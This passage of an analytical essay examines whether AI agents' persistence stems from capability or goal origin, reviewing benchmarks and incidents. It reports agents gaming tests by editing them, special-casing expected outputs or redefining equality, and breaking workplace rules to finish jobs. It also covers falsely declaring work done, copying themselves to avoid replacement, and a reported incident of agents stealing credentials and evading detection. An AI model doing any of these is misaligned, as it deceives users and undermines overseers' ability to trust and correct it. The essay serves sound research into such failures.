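*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. Another version of ImpossibleBench kept the correct test and added a contradictory one. The researchers told agents to follow the written description and not to modify the tests. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

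GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 on 49%. Cheating was generally less common on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, single-file problems. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer.

Some agents cheated by editing the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. A few programs counted how many times the tests had called them and changed their answers based on the count, which can satisfy two contradictory tests.

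Zhong and colleagues then blocked one of these routes by making the tests read-only. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop the other three methods, which GPT-5 and o3 had also used regularly. That matches the blocked-routes model, in which a system with more routes is harder to stop. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero, but it also made agents do worse on the original, solvable tasks.

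It is less clear which goal the agents were pursuing. The user wanted a program that matched the description. An agent that cheated failed to provide one but persistently achieved a passing test result. Developers commonly train coding models by rewarding them for passing tests, so the goal may have come partly from training rather than from the prompt. The goal is derived in either case, so the results support the sufficiency claim.

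These results support the capability claim less well. More capable models generally cheated more, but Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The measure also depends on skill, because it counts an agent as cheating only if the cheat passes the tests.

Other reports from 2025 described similar behaviour. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models such as o3 tampered with a timing function to falsify their scores. Palisade Research found that reasoning models exploited the set-up of a chess task, although Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) that this was a single toy setting. Both reports are evidence for the sufficiency claim.

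### Rules that the agent has read

The last section ended with an agent that might treat a funder's decision as an obstacle or as an instruction to stop. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests nearly the same choice in simulated workplaces. In each of its 97 scenarios, a user hands over a routine job and leaves, and the agent can't finish the job without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and nobody is available to sign. An agent that follows the rule has to leave the job unfinished and report back.

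The researchers put the rule either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's own instructions. They also ran each task with and without added persistence. To add it, they kept the harness's standard instructions to finish the job, appended a sentence telling the agent not to stop until the work was fully done, and had the harness send the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average shares of tasks in which 12 openly available models broke the rule:

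| Where the rule was | Without added persistence | With added persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with added persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these violations, the agent had also written the rule down before breaking it in 89% of cases.

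In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. It stopped twice, and each time the harness sent it back to the task with a reminder. After the second reminder, it noted that an emergency payment option was only for re-sending payments that the bank had returned, then used the option anyway. When the user had stated the same rule in the request, the same model did not make the payment, even after six reminders.

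The two versions used the same rule, tools and model, but differed in whether the model found the rule in a document or received it from the user. The rule worked fairly well at stopping agents when it came from the user, but they more often treated it as something to get around when it came from a document.

The extra persistence came mainly from the instruction to continue. Half of the additional violations occurred before the harness sent any reminder. When the reminders contained only a label identifying them as automatic, violations didn't differ significantly from those in runs without added persistence in 23 of 24 comparisons. The full persistence condition also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. So a typed instruction can make an agent work longer and break more rules even though the agent needs nothing from the task, which supports the sufficiency claim.

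METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a related real incident from July 2026. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in which some agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

### Does more capability mean more persistence?

Task difficulty complicates the comparison because agents tend to cheat more on harder problems. Gui gave coding agents problems from three large software projects after removing later versions that contained the solutions and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the solution. The agents usually tried to solve the problem first and searched for an existing answer when they got stuck, and they rarely did so on easy problems. Gui's count may be somewhat high because it includes looking through installed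 software, which an engineer might do for innocent reasons. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also found more cheating on harder tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models on tasks with planted solutions or hidden tests.

These results support the sufficiency claim, because agents tried another route when one was blocked. But a stronger agent may cheat less only because it gets stuck less often, which may also explain the *SpecBench* results. A fair test of the capability claim needs tasks that are impossible for every agent, or a way to change one agent's ability without changing anything else about it.

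Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to the second approach. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. In one, the model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

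The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploitation rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. It rose about fourfold on average in the coding settings, but by only 43% in the others. Many of the training tasks involved coding, so the models may have learned particular habits as well as general ability. Gui similarly argues that searching for ready-made solutions is a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers, not a sign of intelligence.

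Giving the same trained model more time to reason is a cleaner way to vary search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six exploited loopholes more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited loopholes at least as often without reasoning as with it. This is weak evidence for the capability claim. Reasoning can help a model find a loophole, but it can also lead the model to decide against using it.

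Comparisons between models are stronger evidence against the claim that stubborn goal pursuit comes from optimization power. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 31B broke document rules in 66% of tasks without added persistence, while the similarly sized Qwen 3.8 27B broke them in at most 6.2%. With added persistence, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found rates of shortcut use from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these studies matched models on a full set of abilities, but model size and general strength clearly don't determine how often an agent will cheat.

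Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made it hard for METR (2026) to measure the model's ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids, and normally counts it as failure.

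| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. The largest one also requires extrapolating far beyond the longest tasks. But the gap shows that the agent often got a passing score on long tasks by forbidden routes, which supports the sufficiency claim. (It doesn't show that the agent tried an honest route first.)

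METR detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. Yet METR didn't believe the model's software and research abilities were significantly beyond those of other leading models. If METR is right about both, ability alone can't explain the model's cheating. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

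### What happens when an agent may stop

Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. In one experiment, they told agents that if they found an error in a task, they could flag it for a person, which would end the run. In another, they replaced a loose instruction with a strict one that told agents to stop and explain any faulty tests. Cheating fell sharply:

| Model | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
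|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Option to flag the task and stop | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | Option to flag the task and stop | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | Strict instructions | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Strict instructions | Over 85% | 33% |

The first two rows come from SWE-bench and the last two from LiveCodeBench, so the starting rates aren't comparable. But within each row, the model had the same abilities before and after the change. GPT-5 went from usually cheating to hardly ever cheating. Opus 4.1 started at nearly the same rate as GPT-5 and o3, but the option to stop had much less effect on it.

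Changing the prompt doesn't always work this well. A cautionary prompt in *BAITBENCH* lowered cheating by only about six percentage points. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a way out of impossible tasks, exploitation fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

These results rule out a simple version of the power thesis in which capability alone makes an agent relentless. But they don't support the origin thesis, because the stopping rule that changed GPT-5's behaviour was a line of text unconnected to any need. They fit a version of the power thesis in which ability determines how many ways around an obstacle an agent can find, and the stopping rule determines whether it uses them.

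Agents also stop working when they are supposed to continue. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long simulated cases in which they had to act on behalf of patients, with a limit of 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared that it had finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs reached the limit. Most of the agents that stopped early had started the work, and many reported that the case was complete when it wasn't.

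In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents had to build whole software projects from written descriptions. Qwen3-Thinking declared its work finished too early in 49% of the tasks. GPT-5 tended to stop and ask whether to proceed, although no user was there to answer.

The evidence suggests that this comes from a failure of search or checking rather than from a lack of motivation, which *Agon* argued was the cause of abandoned research. *BABA-Bench* found that agents mainly failed to finish because they didn't find the route to the required outcome. *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests that Qwen3-Thinking mistakenly treated its work as already verified, which would give it no reason to continue, however much depended on the result.

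GPT-5's tendency to stop and ask also contrasts with its high cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench*. One likely reason is that the harness in the main experiments didn't let it stop. The harness reported the failed tests after each submission and required the agent to use a fixed number of turns. Across all models, allowing repeated submissions raised cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, so at least a little of the persistence came from the harness.

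### Are the failures systematic or random?

An agent that fails might be steadily pursuing the wrong outcome, or it might just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, so it measures errors the model makes consistently. Variance is how widely individual results scatter around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is random.

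For software repair, each unit test counts as 1 if the model's program passes it and 0 if not. If the program passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the average result is p and the correct result is 1. The systematic part of the error is (1 − p)² and the random part is p(1 − p), for a total of 1 − p.

| Runs that pass the test | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
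| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The last two rows have equal randomness, but the more successful model has four times the incoherence score because it has so little systematic error. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't mean that a model is less reliable.

The clearest finding is that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, but the pattern appeared among runs on the same task too. Errors were more random in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, even though the average scores were similar.

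Model size had a mixed effect on how random the errors were. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less random on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models got larger, systematic error fell much faster than random error. The researchers infer that the models learned what to aim for faster than they learned to act coherently over many steps.

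They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the expectation that long tasks will produce relentless agents, because an agent that changes course with every extra step won't keep returning to one target.

However, the measure compares separate runs, whereas tenacity is about what an agent does after a setback within one run. An agent might try a different approach and fail in a different way in each run, yet keep aiming at the same outcome. Incoherence is also a share of the errors rather than their total. In the imitation experiment, larger models still ended up closer to the minimum, so they did better if tenacity is defined as reaching the same outcome.

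Random errors also don't have to build up if something corrects them. When the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Agents acting in the world often can't undo an action and try it again, but a replanning loop might correct some errors. A larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly in most models.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit of their study, which is that they used tasks with well-defined correct answers. They expect systematic error to dominate where the training objective is poorly specified, and the cheating studies are closer to that case. With added persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of tasks in *Unfinished-Bench*. If we count each violation as an error and that figure is close to the model's true average rate, the random share of the error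 can't be more than about 10%. This is because a rule that the model breaks with probability q has a random share of 1 − q, and the tasks with the highest q contribute most to the total error. So some agents fail quite consistently when finishing a job conflicts with a rule.

*The Hot Mess of AI* therefore weakens the capability claim on long tasks, where more capable agents don't necessarily behave more consistently. It has little effect on the sufficiency claim, because an erratic agent can still get past an obstacle in many of its runs.

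### The prompting objection

Critics object that researchers tell the models to behave this way. Quanta Magazine makes this case about a well-known test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. Hinton had told an audience that a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to another server, and that it really didn't want to be shut down. The essay points out that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and had added "Nothing else matters." They also gave it a company email explaining that its replacement wouldn't pursue that goal, along with information about how it might copy itself. (Hinton told the magazine that he had based his remarks on a different source, Anthropic's published report on Claude 4.)

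The objection is a good argument against the claim that the chatbot had developed a will to survive. The prompt contained a goal that shutdown would defeat and an instruction to disregard everything else, so we don't need to assume a self-grounded goal to explain the result.

But the power thesis is about assigned goals, and according to the essay, the chatbot did pursue one past an obstacle. So the test supports the sufficiency claim, even though it doesn't show what Hinton took such tests to show. It offers little support for the capability claim, because the researchers supplied both the goal and the way around the obstacle, so the chatbot hardly had to search.

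A stronger form of the objection is that such prompts remove every ordinary reason to stop, so we can learn little from the results about agents in normal use. *Unfinished-Bench* provides a rough check. Its agents broke rules written in documents in 32.2% of tasks when given only an ordinary work request, and in 43.6% when the prompt also pressed them to persist. Most of the rule-breaking therefore didn't depend on the pressure. But the researchers designed every task so that the request conflicted with the rule, which presumably happens less often in real jobs.

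The Quanta essay describes another case in which people supplied some of the persistence. In 2023, reports spread that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle it couldn't solve, and had pretended to have impaired vision. Researchers had in fact told it to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and contacted the worker on its behalf. They also reminded it what to do when it lost track of the task halfway through.

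## Replies from those who hold that goal origin matters

In the TaskRabbit test, researchers supplied both the goal and some of the persistence. Some philosophers and biologists think that people supply every machine's goals in much the same way, and that this makes machines fundamentally different from organisms. Some of their arguments are about what it means to have a goal. Others lead to the testable prediction that machines without needs will lack certain abilities or motives.

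### Goals imposed from outside

Jaeger argues that an algorithm only acts on someone's behalf, and he supports this by contrasting algorithms with organisms. An organism's main goal is to stay alive, and nobody told it to pursue that goal, whereas people supply a program's instructions, data and target. He includes language models, because people set their task even when it is as abstract as finding patterns in a huge body of text in order to continue it. A program also does no work to stay in existence. People can store, erase and reload it as often as they like, and it will perform just as well.

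Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson take a similar view of language models. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* quotes their claim that "models are tools, not agents", built by people to serve human interests and values. Luka Zurkic, who wrote the main part of the article, adds that an AI has no intrinsic need that makes it act, so it loses its purpose without human guidance.

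Andreas Matthias replies in the same article that this is equally true of soldiers. An army that devastates a country has no intrinsic need to do so and depends on its leaders' instructions, but it is still dangerous. Matthias expects that if robots become a danger to humanity, it will be because they are endlessly obedient.

Machines are a better example than soldiers, because a defender of the origin thesis could say that soldiers obey to meet their own needs, such as eating, avoiding punishment and getting home. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke written rules to finish payments and other office jobs that they had nothing to gain from. Anyone guarding the money would have had the same problem whether the goal was the agent's own or the user's.

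A supporter of the power thesis can accept much of what Jaeger says, because none of it makes a machine easier to stop. Jaeger insists that if a machine's goals come from people, then people are responsible for what it does, and he calls for regulation and for designs that prevent anyone from mistaking a program for a person. Ofria was responsible for his experiment but still needed three attempts to keep copying speeds flat. Jaeger may also be right that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the living beings who use them. A chess program is no better off for winning, and nobody could deter it with a threat, because it has nothing to lose.

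It can also be hard to say on whose behalf a machine is acting. The agent in the platform game, for example, had a goal that came from outside it but that nobody had chosen. It was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

### Can a system without needs tell what matters?

A more ambitious argument is that needs make a system more capable. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that only organisms can find truly new uses for things. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, trace this to a more basic ability, which is recognising what is relevant in a world too large for anyone to describe completely. Put together, the argument goes like this:

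1. *The world is large.* Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window, and one can't deduce each use from the others.
2. *Framing comes first.* Before a system can solve a problem, it has to pick out the few features of the situation that matter.
3. *Relevance depends on goals.* A feature matters to a system only if it helps or hinders something the system is trying to do.
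4. *No algorithm can do the framing in general.* To search for the relevant features, an algorithm would first need a definition of the space to search. Choosing that space is another problem of relevance, which needs a search space of its own, and so on without end.
5. *Organisms do it all the time.* Because they can die, some things are good for them and others are bad, and this lets them sort what matters from what doesn't.
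6. *Therefore*, only organisms can exploit truly new opportunities. A machine can't go beyond the frame that its designers and its training provided.

If the argument is right, goal origin is itself a source of optimization power. The power thesis might still technically be true, since it rules out only an effect of origin that is independent of search, planning and options. But engineers could no longer expect to keep making a machine more tenacious just by improving its planning, because a machine without needs would eventually reach a limit.

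Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, agree that things matter to living beings because their existence is precarious, and they doubt that deep neural networks or robots have solved the problem of meaning. But they also think scientists need a different view of nature, and a reviewer's report published with the paper describes their case for one that is nondeterministic and has room for subjective influences. The reviewer agrees that this step is necessary but doesn't think it is enough. So even researchers who accept the link between life and meaning haven't settled how meaning affects what a creature does.

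### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues illustrate the argument with a robot that has to open a coconut. Throwing the coconut against a wall doesn't work, and the only tool is an engine block that the robot has been using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, the robot might discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners. But it can't know that this will be useful, or that pushing the block to the left won't be. The solution may also take several steps, none of which can be deduced from the others. Since the robot can't tell whether it is making progress, they conclude that it could succeed only by blind luck.

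Suppose the robot has 100 possible actions and must perform the right four in the right order, with no sign of progress until the coconut opens. There are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take more than three years. If the robot knows enough about nuts and hard objects to narrow the choice to five sensible actions at each step, there are only 5⁴, or 625, sequences, which would take about ten minutes.

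The robot mainly lacks a good world model, and it isn't clear how a need would provide one. Hunger gives a crow a reason to want a nut open, but no information about sharp corners. All living things are precarious, but they differ enormously in how well they improvise. Roli and colleagues are impressed by the complex problems that New Caledonian crows can solve, and they think bacteria can improvise only in a much more limited way. Both can die, so precariousness can't explain why crows improvise better.

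People have written a great deal about nuts and hard objects, and a machine can get much of the knowledge it needs from that text. A language model trained on it can easily suggest striking the coconut against a corner of the engine block. Roli and colleagues reply that if a robot's program already allowed it to infer the solution, using that solution doesn't count as discovering a new opportunity. They say much the same about deep learning, because the training's designers determine what counts as success.

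### How the prediction has fared

On a natural reading, Jaeger's argument implies that machines will do well under the conditions they were built for and fail when conditions change. Making them bigger shouldn't help, because Jaeger holds that agency depends on organization, not scale. Some of the evidence fits. The Atari agents, for example, coped much worse with altered games than people did.

Language-model agents fit the prediction less well. In *ImpossibleBench*, some cheated by redefining equality, an improvised use of an ordinary programming tool. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, METR found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Jaeger had expected algorithms to rely on people to affect the world for the foreseeable future. These agents broke into another company's systems, although they used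 tools and connections that people had built.

Roli and colleagues could reply that all these tricks were implicit in the software. They say this about Avida, the system in which Lenski's populations evolved the ability to compare numbers. In their view, its organisms can become predators or parasites, but only by combining possibilities the set-up already contained. Even if they are right, such a system can be hard to block, as Ofria found.

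If "new" excludes everything that a machine's program and data made possible, then nothing a machine does could refute the argument, but the argument also doesn't predict which obstacles will stop a machine. Roli and colleagues consider a related objection, that their argument would have no practical importance if nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation. They answer that their account also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, so it explains more than a theory that treats organisms as information processors. That may be a good reason to accept it as a theory of organisms, but it isn't a reason to expect machines to give up.

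### Do the premises hold?

The endless regress in step 4 threatens any system that tries to work out what is relevant from first principles. A bacterium doesn't do that. As Jaeger notes, evolution has given it mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins, and training might give a machine similar filters. Jaeger and colleagues object that a rule of thumb helps only if the system can already recognise the situations it suits. But a trained network can also learn to recognise situations, although it will sometimes make mistakes, as organisms do.

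Step 5 assumes that only a system with its own existence at stake can tell what matters, but step 3 requires only a goal. Checkmate is a derived goal, and it is enough to make some chess pieces matter more than others. Jaeger and colleagues grant that motivation people impose on a system can imitate some aspects of internal motivation, though they insist that true internal motivation comes only from precariousness. They would still have to show that the imitation makes a system worse at getting around obstacles.

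Roli and colleagues also say that a machine's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from the history of its internal organization. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model has such a history in its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and in the text of the current session. The commenter is right that models have a kind of memory, and a system needs memory to learn from a setback. But a model's history, unlike an organism's, doesn't include building and maintaining its own body.

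A more modest version of the argument may well be correct. Roli and colleagues compare the argument to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system contains true statements it can't prove. Mathematicians still use number theory for most problems. Roli and colleagues say that people can always extend a model of an organism to cover behaviour it missed, and they accept that powerful AI systems with quite general abilities may be possible. If the situations machines can't handle are about as rare as unprovable statements are in ordinary mathematics, machines will be able to handle most obstacles.

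The argument is also more convincing about choosing goals than about pursuing them. A machine without an assigned task may have no basis for deciding what is worth doing, but that would limit its initiative only until someone gave it a task.

### Survival as a means and as an end

Hinton argues in Quanta Magazine that a capable agent would adopt survival as a subgoal. His argument doesn't require the machine to care about itself. AI researchers call this subgoal instrumental self-preservation. In the most famous example, a machine told to make paper clips also tries to protect itself and to accumulate resources and power.

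Di Paolo thinks caring about survival takes much more than this. A machine would need a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that any of it would last. He imagines a robot that keeps its skills only by using them, but can overheat when it does. It needs those skills to cool down and recharge, so it has to balance practice against its temperature and energy. Language models aren't organized like this. A chatbot would be in a similar position only if its output held the underlying model together, so that saying the wrong thing would put its existence at risk.

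The essay concludes from this that Hinton's argument fails, but Hinton and Di Paolo are describing different motives. A machine that protects itself only as a means to its goal will sacrifice itself when that serves the goal better, as a guided missile does when it hits its target, but Di Paolo's robot wouldn't. So Di Paolo may be right that an animal's drive to live can't be a subgoal, and Hinton may still be right that a capable machine will sometimes resist being switched off.

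A change to Apollo's test could help tell these motives apart. In the original, the replacement model wasn't going to pursue the chatbot's goal. If the replacement had the same goal and was better at achieving it, a chatbot that valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to copy itself to another server, but one that valued survival only as a means to its goal would not.

Di Paolo's robot is a problem for the claim that needs make a machine more tenacious. He says that if someone gave it a job that might make it overheat, it might answer, "Isn't it better if I do it tomorrow?" He used to ask his students whether they wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably find a trip to Mars too risky and tell them to go instead. Such a robot would put its own upkeep ahead of its users' goals, unless it had to do its job to keep running, as many people have to work to pay for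 food.

A defender of the origin thesis could say that a goal grounded in a machine's own needs makes the machine more tenacious, but only in pursuing that goal. If so, a machine with no needs would be more worrying to someone who fears that machines will pursue assigned tasks too stubbornly.

### Why nobody takes over the world to fetch a coffee

Mitchell's objection to Hinton was that nobody fetching a cup of coffee first tries to accumulate the world's resources.

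One answer is that such precautions would cost far more than they were worth. Suppose that finishing a task has value V, that there is a probability q that someone will switch the machine off before it finishes, and that preventing this would cost c. If nothing else matters to the machine, self-protection is worthwhile only if

q × V > c

The probability q is higher for longer tasks. The table is based on the assumptions that the chance of being switched off is 0.1% each day and that preventing this sacrifices value equal to 5% of V.

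| Length of task | Chance of being switched off first | Is prevention worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | No |
| 30 days | 3% | No |
| 100 days | 9.5% | Yes |
| 1 year | 31% | Yes |

With these numbers, prevention becomes worthwhile when a task takes about 52 days. Fetching a coffee takes a few minutes, so an agent that reasoned this way would just fetch it. People are also more cautious about long projects. Someone starting a business, for example, may buy insurance and build up savings.

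Mitchell also mentions that nobody imagines Sora, a program that generates videos, worrying about being shut off. She thinks people suspect chatbots of a survival instinct because chatbots use language so effectively. That may explain the suspicion, but Sora also has no way to prevent a shutdown while it makes a video, so the power thesis wouldn't predict that Sora would protect itself either.

The formula shows when self-protection would benefit an agent, not that real machines would choose it, so it can't resolve Mitchell's doubts about whether intelligence works through subgoals. To resist a shutdown, an agent would have to know about it, find a way to interfere and treat it as an obstacle rather than an instruction to stop. Apollo's test provides little evidence that agents would do all this by themselves, because the prompt contributed so much to the result.

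Mitchell thinks that people base their picture of ruthless AI on large corporations, an idea she takes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang argues that corporations can do enormous damage as they pursue value for their shareholders. Corporations are an ambiguous example for the dispute about origin, because a corporation's goal is derived but the people who pursue it have needs of their own.

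### Drives that came from evolution

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* that people have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce one. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, responded in an online discussion with the example of a robot that has no survival instinct but would still prevent its own shutdown. The robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. If there is any chance that a person will switch it off first, and it can prevent this without losing any reward, its best policy is to do so.

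LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could build in safeguards. Both points are sensible. A large penalty for interfering with people, for example, would raise c. But the first point holds only if the task ends with delivery. A robot responsible for keeping an office supplied with coffee would always have more to deliver, so it would still have a reason to resist.

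Russell's example shows that a derived goal can be enough to make self-protection the best policy. But it is a thought experiment, so it gives no evidence of how often trained systems find or follow such a policy.

Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, links motivation to mortality. He contrasts AI's computational tradition with a cybernetic one inspired by artificial life research. He credits the cybernetic tradition with making deep learning possible, but says that researchers have still overwhelmingly framed AI computationally, as building tools with no motivations of their own. He writes that if robots ever seemed to be taking over, the blame might lie exclusively with their human users, because the robots "could not care less".

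Harvey may well be right about the blame, but a robot that doesn't care about its own survival isn't very reassuring, because it doesn't care about the people in its way either. It would also lack the fear and exhaustion that often make living creatures give up.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks that people confuse two kinds of goal. He says evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that stay the same across situations, a sense of self, and a deep impulse to preserve it. Programmed goals, in his view, are narrow and depend on context, and a language model will stay idle indefinitely if nobody prompts it. But that only shows that somebody has to start the model. A chess program also waits for someone to begin a game, and then it tries relentlessly to win.

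Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't intend anything, but its genes have an interest in the outcome, because the markings affect how many copies of those genes survive. He says a deployed language model shows only the appearance of deception, because nothing about its future depends on whether it fools anyone. However, an interest that explains how a trait arose doesn't have to be present for the trait to work. A sterile moth can't pass on its genes, but its markings would fool a bird just as well. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

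Boudry and the enactivists also disagree about which origin matters. Boudry ties interests to a history of competition between replicators, which a cell formed by chance, like Weber and Varela's, wouldn't have. Ofria's organisms did compete to replicate, so playing dead during the test might count as real deception by Boudry's standard, but not by the enactivists'.

### Wild and domesticated machines

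Boudry bases his optimism largely on a comparison with domestication. People have controlled the development of every AI system so far, much as they controlled the breeding of dogs. Engineers may not understand what goes on inside these systems, but breeders selected the traits they wanted for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. Boudry also quotes Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

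Domestication can produce persistence as well as docility, because breeders select for whatever is useful to them. Shepherds have bred dogs that will work for hours, and companies want agents that can finish long jobs. Such selection could make agents more stubborn about assigned tasks without making them want to dominate people. The reinforcement-learning agents that got past deliberate blocks had no needs of their own, which shows that persistence doesn't require needs. Sheepdogs can't show this because they do have needs.

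People also disagree about whether AI systems are unified enough to have drives. Drexler notes that developers increasingly combine dozens of specialised models, some of which exist only for a single brief task. Séb Krier of Google criticises forecasters at the AI Futures Project for assuming that advanced AI must be a single entity with its own drives. The project replies that AI companies' own staff talk about their models' motivations because doing so is useful and predictive. Both sides could be right, since hundreds of short-lived agents may together pursue an outcome persistently even if none lasts long enough to have a stable drive.

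One of Boudry's readers thinks the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed "functional self-preservation". The reader says they stole credentials, moved their command system between public services over a weekend, and set up many short-lived sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to avoid detection. If the description is accurate, the behavior resembles Hinton's kind of self-preservation, because avoiding detection helped the agents continue with the task. It isn't evidence that they valued survival for its own sake.

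Boudry concedes that natural selection in the wild could produce machines with drives of their own and an instinct for self-preservation, perhaps after millions of rounds of copying and competition. He therefore supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Roli and colleagues have a similar worry about machines that engineers might one day build from living cells. They think an artificial intelligence that could choose its own goals would, by definition, not be aligned with human interests, and that people might not be able to control it.

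## What changes when machines are given needs of their own

Researchers have tried to give machines drives of their own more quickly than natural selection would, by building something like a need into a simulated robot, a neural network or a language-model agent. A need gives a system a reason to act but also affects when it stops, and one of these effects can increase the system's persistence while the other reduces it.

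### What makes a system stop

Systems stop trying for at least five reasons:

- *Success.* A chess program stops once it has given checkmate, because the game is over.
- *Satiation.* A fed bacterium or a thermostat in a warm room has enough for now, but it starts again when the level drops.
- *A competing need.* A thirsty animal leaves its food to look for water.
- *A spent budget.* An evolutionary algorithm ends after a set number of rounds, whether or not it has found anything.
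- *An instruction.* A strict prompt nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming problems.

Only satiation and competing needs have much to do with being alive, and the thermostat shows that satiation doesn't require life.

Some of these rules are easier to override than others. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a system built purely on optimization can't treat any limit as absolute. The system gives the limit a weight and trades it off against its other goals, so it carries on where a genuine agent would stop. That seems right for a limit written as a penalty, since a large enough reward will outweigh it. But a budget can work differently if a separate program enforces it. A program that cuts an agent off after 150 actions will do so however close the agent is to finishing, unless the agent can tamper with the program.

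### Reward that runs out

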